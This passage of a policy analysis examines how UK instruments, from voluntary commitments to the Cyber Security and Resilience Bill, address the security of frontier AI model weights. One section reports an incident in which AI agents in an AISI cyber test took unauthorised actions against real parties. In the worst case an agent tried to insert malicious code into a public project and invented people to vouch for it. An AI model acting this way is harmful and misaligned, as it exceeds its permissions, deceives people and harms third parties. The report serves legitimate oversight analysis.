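The ratings are the experts' judgements, and the study presents them as indicative. Across all threats, permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to tamper with the model. The study also cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta shared the model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

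A developer could avoid these risks by letting testers only send prompts, but testers who see only the answers can misjudge why a model behaves as it does and may miss dangers. RUSI therefore recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation. The study suggests reducing the risk by, for example, letting testers examine weights only inside protected hardware, blocking exports, screening their staff and making their logins expire automatically. Many of these measures would also protect weights from a developer's own employees, so a company with strong internal security should be able to let testers see more.

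Testers who use models with safeguards switched off need particularly good security. A criminal who stole one of their logins would have much of what stolen weights provide, without needing chips to run the model. The developer could still close the account, but a few days of access might be enough for a serious attack.

The danger can also come from the model being tested, a risk that Hurel and colleagues mention but mostly leave aside. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people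 to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's systems, and the institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means. But AISI had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no system for watching the tests live. It noticed the activity only when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

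AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC. It had resumed most testing by 1 October.

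## Whether the UK places demands on frontier developers

AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous but cannot make the company act on the warning. Several other British documents bear on how frontier developers guard their weights, and a bill now before Parliament has regulators and fines behind it. Four questions help to show whether any of them places a demand on a developer:

- Who has to act?
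- What exactly do they have to do?
- Who checks that they have done it?
- What happens if they have not?

Most of what the UK has written about model weights is closer to a leaflet asking restaurants to take food safety seriously than to food hygiene law. Such a leaflet identifies who should act, but it sets no specific standard, inspection or penalty. Food hygiene law covers all four. A restaurant in England must keep chilled food at 8°C or below, a council inspector can check the temperature, and the council can prosecute the owner.

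### The promises of 2023 and 2024

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is one of the earliest and clearest British statements on securing model weights. The UK government published it on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, to set out good practice for frontier AI companies. It describes security controls, "including securing model weights", as key underpinnings of an AI system's safety, and lists them alongside model evaluations, sharing information with government and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities.

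The paper was written for frontier developers, whereas the Code also covers other organisations, such as a charity with a chatbot. The paper created no obligation. In a press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government said the paper's processes "do not represent government policy that must be enacted". Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their own policies at the government's request, but a company that then ignored its policy would not have broken any UK rule.

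Sixteen companies were the first to sign the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced on 21 May 2024 at the summit that followed Bletchley. Others had joined by February 2025. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories committed to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for model weights that they have not made public. The wording is almost the same as that of a voluntary commitment the White House obtained from leading American companies in July 2023.

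This promise goes further than the later Code in one respect, because it names insiders. But it only commits companies to "invest" in safeguards, without saying how much. A company would meet that wording whether it spent £1 million or £300 million a year on guarding its weights.

All 16 signatories also said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Many did, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published company policies. In the first version, from August 2024, METR noted that every policy it studied committed the company to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. So the Seoul process led companies to link security to capability,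 which the Code does not do.

However, each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether it has met them and can change them. The ETO AGORA text lets companies change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly. If a company decides that it cannot keep out state attackers by itself, as Anthropic reportedly has, this commitment requires it to explain that decision publicly but not to improve its security.

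### Memoranda with developers and letters to their possible victims

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are statements of shared intent, mainly about using AI in public services, supporting research and working with AISI. Either side can stop cooperating without breaking a contract. The memoranda may make it easier for an official to ask how a developer guards its weights, but a developer that declines to answer risks only losing the government's goodwill.

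The memoranda also give the government a reason to avoid a public argument about a company's security if a ministry plans to run a service on that company's model. But as a large customer, the government can ask for things during procurement that it otherwise could not.

An open letter in April 2026 and a statement from the UK's financial authorities dealt with the growing danger from AI-enabled attacks. Both were written for businesses that might be attacked, as part of the policy of strengthening possible victims. Banks have good reason to take the statement seriously because financial regulators supervise them. But neither document contains any request or requirement for the companies whose models attackers might use.

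### The promised frontier AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. As of early December 2026, it has not introduced such a bill, so there is no government draft that could cover the security of model weights.

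In September 2026, ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Members of the House of Lords were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

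On 12 October the AI minister set out the government's plans to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, writing that the UK could not leave it to AI companies alone to judge and handle the risks of their technology (Narayan, 2026). Most of the measures concerned the government's own capacity. For example, the government would extend a programme in which AI had helped find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan did not announce a frontier AI bill or mention model weights.

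Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Constantin (2026) drew on the same interview for the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Reynolds does not run AI policy, which moved to the Cabinet Office in the summer, so the government could still change course, but his answer makes a frontier AI bill look unlikely in the near future.

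Proposals from Parliament do not focus on weights either. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed ministers to obtain "last-resort" powers for AI emergencies. The possible causes it lists include hostile uses of AI by states and others, and cyber attacks by autonomous systems. An attack with a stolen model would fit that description, but the power would come too late, because a minister can order a UK data centre to switch off a model but cannot reach a copy on a foreign intelligence service's computers.

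The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework, none of which is headed "weight theft". The nearest is the lack of controls on what companies do with a model before release, including training, internal use and containment. Another gap is the lack of safeguards for "irreversible release", meaning the publication of weights that nobody can then take back. Theft can have the same result without the developer deciding to release anything. A law written to close these gaps could easily include weight security, but it could also regulate publication in detail without requiring developers to protect their weights from theft.

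### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill reaches

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to binding law on the subject. It updates the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which require operators of essential services, such as power and water companies, to manage cyber risks. By the start of December, the bill had nearly passed through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

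*Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the trade association ADS, explains who would come under the rules for the first time. They include data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and about 1,000 medium and large managed service providers, which run or secure other organisations' computer systems. The twelve sector regulators would also be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. The paper does not list training a frontier model among the activities covered.

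The bill can still affect model weights held in Britain. A minister told the Lords in July that data centres above a certain size would have to take steps to secure their networks, according to Westminster Brief's text of the debate. If a developer keeps a copy of its model in such a data centre to serve British customers, the operator's security protects that copy too.

How much the bill protects AI models depends on which company controls the building, the servers and their security. Suppose an American developer rents a hall in a British data centre and installs its own servers, while the operator provides the building, electricity and cooling. A thief who bribes one of the operator's technicians to get at the servers is exploiting a weakness the operator should have dealt with. But if the thief breaks into the servers over the internet, he may never touch the operator's systems, and the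 operator's duties would do little to stop the theft. If the developer also rents the servers from a cloud company, more of the security is handled by a company that the bill may cover.

The reporting rules may be more useful against theft. The bill would cover significant incidents that affect the security of systems even if they don't disrupt a service, Business Quarter reported. This matters because a model keeps running normally when a thief copies its weights. A regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Data centre operators and some other providers would also have to tell customers who were likely to have suffered harm, such as the developer in the example of the bribed technician.

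Such a report would come from the data centre or service provider, not the developer. A frontier developer that discovered a theft from its own offices in California would have no duty under these rules to tell anyone in Britain.

### The October amendment and the power to exclude suppliers

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. After consultation with industry, detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act.

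Critics read it much more broadly. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier. Both descriptions could be true, since a government can take a broad power and at first use it only to study incidents.

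Even on Smith's reading, the power to designate critical suppliers would be poorly suited to protecting model weights. A supplier is critical because an essential service depends on it. A regulator could therefore concern itself with the security of the systems that deliver a model to an electricity company, and those systems hold the model's weights. But the case for guarding weights is strongest for unreleased models, and no electricity company depends on those. Unless the secondary legislation covered a designated developer's whole business, the weights of its unreleased models might remain outside the rules.

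Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported on another amendment, published in August, that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a vendor or to remove its products. The proposal adapts the powers that the UK used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. In principle, a minister could use it against an AI developer with dangerously poor security.

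Ministers would have no duty to send the vendor a copy of an exclusion order, and could forbid the customer to discuss it. A developer might therefore lose customers without knowing why, and so be unable to fix the security problem. An exclusion order issued after a theft would also penalise British users of the model without affecting the thief. The power would do more to improve security if ministers openly threatened to use it before any theft.

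### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who has to act | What they have to do about weights | Who checks | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging processes*, 2023 | Frontier developers | Secure them | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Invest in cyber security and insider-threat safeguards | The companies themselves | Public criticism |
| The Code, January 2025 | Any developer with confidential weights | Put "proportionate protections" in place | Nobody by default | Cannot claim to follow the Code |
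| EN 304 223, December 2025 | Any developer with confidential weights | The same | An assessor, if a customer or regulator wants one | Cannot claim to meet the standard |
| Memoranda of understanding, 2025 | The government and three developers | Nothing enforceable | The parties | Loss of goodwill |
| Open letter and financial authorities' statement | Businesses that may come under attack | Nothing | – | – |
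| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, service providers, critical suppliers | Secure their own systems, which may hold weights | Sector regulators | Fines |
| AI amendment to the bill, October 2026 | Depends on secondary legislation | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

No outside body checks whether frontier developers follow the documents written for them, and the bill that provides for regulators and fines applies mainly to other companies. Nothing in the table sets frontier developers a specific level of security for model weights and backs it with both an independent check and a penalty.

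### How a voluntary standard can bind

A standard can become binding without a law on frontier AI if someone with power over a developer insists on it. This could happen with EN 304 223 in several ways, though each has problems when applied to model weights.

Procurement is the most direct way to make developers follow the standard. A government department can require compliance from any developer that sells it an AI system, just as central government has required Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some contracts since 2014. Most buyers, however, care about their own data and whether the system works. A hospital has little reason to pay extra so that nobody can steal a model and attack a bank with it. The state has more reason to pay, because it also bears some of the cost of attacks on everyone else. It could ask for more than the standard requires, such as protection against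 a named class of attacker and proof from an outside reviewer.

A private customer, such as a bank, can likewise require its AI supplier to meet the standard and end the contract if the supplier does not. But English courts generally award damages only for the claimant's own loss. If thieves copy the model and use it against a water company, the bank may have lost nothing, and the water company has no contract to enforce.

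Insurers can charge less to companies with better security, or refuse to cover those without it. Their influence depends on how much they would have to pay after a theft. Suppose the invented laboratory, which can reduce its yearly chance of theft from 8% to 2% by spending an extra £240 million, has a policy that pays out £500 million after a theft. Better security reduces the insurer's expected payment from £40 million to £10 million, so the insurer could offer a discount of at most about £30 million, which is too little to persuade the laboratory to buy the extra security. The discount would be much larger if the policy also covered claims from the theft's victims and those victims could win them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists liability and redress among the ten gaps it identifies.

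Finally, a law can refer to a standard. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill provides for a statutory code of practice, which could tell regulated organisations to follow EN 304 223. The bill would let ministers change, by regulation, how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny the code needs. Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing that power in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). The code would apply only to organisations that the bill covers.

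The UK has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In October 2018 it published a code for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned that code into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, and the requirements took effect on 29 April 2024.

That history is encouraging for supporters of the Code of Practice on AI, but it also suggests that some of the code's provisions might not become law. The 2018 code had 13 guidelines, and the first legal requirements drew on only three: no easily guessable default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a stated period for security updates. An inspector can check each of these fairly easily. "Proportionate protections" for weights is much harder to check, so it is unlikely to be among the first legal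 requirements unless someone defines it. The process also took five and a half years. At the same pace, the AI Code of January 2025 would become law in mid-2030.

### The case for a statutory duty

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, rights for people who suffer harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. This argument applies to the Code, which does not define "proportionate". A developer that decides what the word means also decides how much risk other people should bear from a theft, though most of them are not its customers and have no say.

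Supporters of regulation also point out that nobody is required to check whether companies keep their promises. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the expert report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the companies' commitments but told Tech Monitor that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The committee lists the lack of independent verification as a separate gap. Verification matters more for weight security than for most other commitments, because customers notice when a model is slow or wrong but cannot see who has access to its weights.

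The government accepts part of this argument. Narayan defended AISI's independent tests, which check such things as whether a model can break into a network, by saying that the UK cannot rely solely on companies to manage the risks. The same reasoning applies to security, so the government probably should not rely on a developer's word alone about whether a spy could copy its model.

### The case against

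Companies build frontier models mainly in the United States and China, and Reynolds objected that a British law could restrict the UK's access to them, Business Quarter reported. Smith similarly argues that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and needs the best foreign models to find and fix flaws in its software as quickly as attackers can exploit them.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures show that the concern is real but suggest that it is limited. The UK's rate was 7% even without a law on frontier AI. If a British law raised the rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. That could matter a great deal if one of the four was the best model for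 finding software flaws. The comparison is rough because the EU and the UK also differ in their rules on data, competition and online content.

This objection is in one way stronger when applied to weight security. If Parliament required any company selling a frontier model in Britain to protect its weights against state hackers, a developer might leave the British market instead. British defenders would then lose access to the model, while a foreign intelligence service could still steal it from a data centre in Texas and use it against British targets.

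The objection applies less strongly to a duty to protect model weights. Reynolds was answering calls for compulsory tests, which can delay a release while officials examine the model. Protecting weights is mostly a one-time expense that covers all of a company's markets. A developer that already meets the EU code of practice would have done much of the work required by a similar British duty, so that duty would give it little reason to leave the UK, though a much stricter one could.

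Detailed rules can also become outdated. The Seoul signatories said they were keeping their approaches open to change because the science was still evolving. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which favours legislation, agrees that regulation will have to become more flexible. A rule written in January 2026 for models that could complete the cyber range The Last Ones would have applied to no models. By May it would have applied to models from two companies, and by November a model needed a much harder range to stand out from others.

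A general duty would stay useful for longer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that duty has remained in force as workplace machinery has changed. The phrase is about as vague as the Code's "proportionate", but inspectors and courts have spent fifty years deciding what it means in particular workplaces, whereas nobody outside the company has to decide what the Code's wording means. But a regulator of frontier developers would have to learn the job quickly, with only a few companies to learn from, while dealing with some of the world's best-paid security engineers.

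Ministers also value the early access to models that they get through cooperation. Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access to models before release, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. By then AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A company in a legal dispute with the British state might be less willing to share its next model early.

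The same episode can also support the case for a legal requirement. After reports in September that two companies might withhold their models, the government needed diplomacy, American help and a royal invitation to Scotland to keep access that a law could have required. The arrangement worked this time, but a future government may have less goodwill to draw on, and other developers may not be swayed by such an invitation.

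### Narrower duties and an international route

Parliament could stop short of a full duty of security and require a developer that sells in the UK to tell the NCSC within 24 hours if it has reason to believe that someone has copied its weights. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already sets that deadline for other companies, and the committee's proposals include mandatory incident reporting. Such a duty would cost little and would warn defenders in the months when a thief's advantage is greatest. It would not help with thefts that the developer failed to notice, and it might discourage companies from investigating possible thefts thoroughly.

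Parliament could also require each frontier developer to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, as signatories to the EU code are asked to do. The law could then penalise false statements even if it let each company choose its own level of security. Hostile states might use published statements to decide which developer to target first, so developers would have to give the details to officials in confidence.

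Reynolds's view that no single country could pass an effective law does not rule out an international agreement. The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on how the UK could use that position to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. A common rule would remove developers' incentive to leave one market for another. Each country would also need a way to check foreign developers without learning the secrets the rule is meant to protect. Narayan has said the government will explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how AI systems are developed and operated, but the October statement set no timetable.
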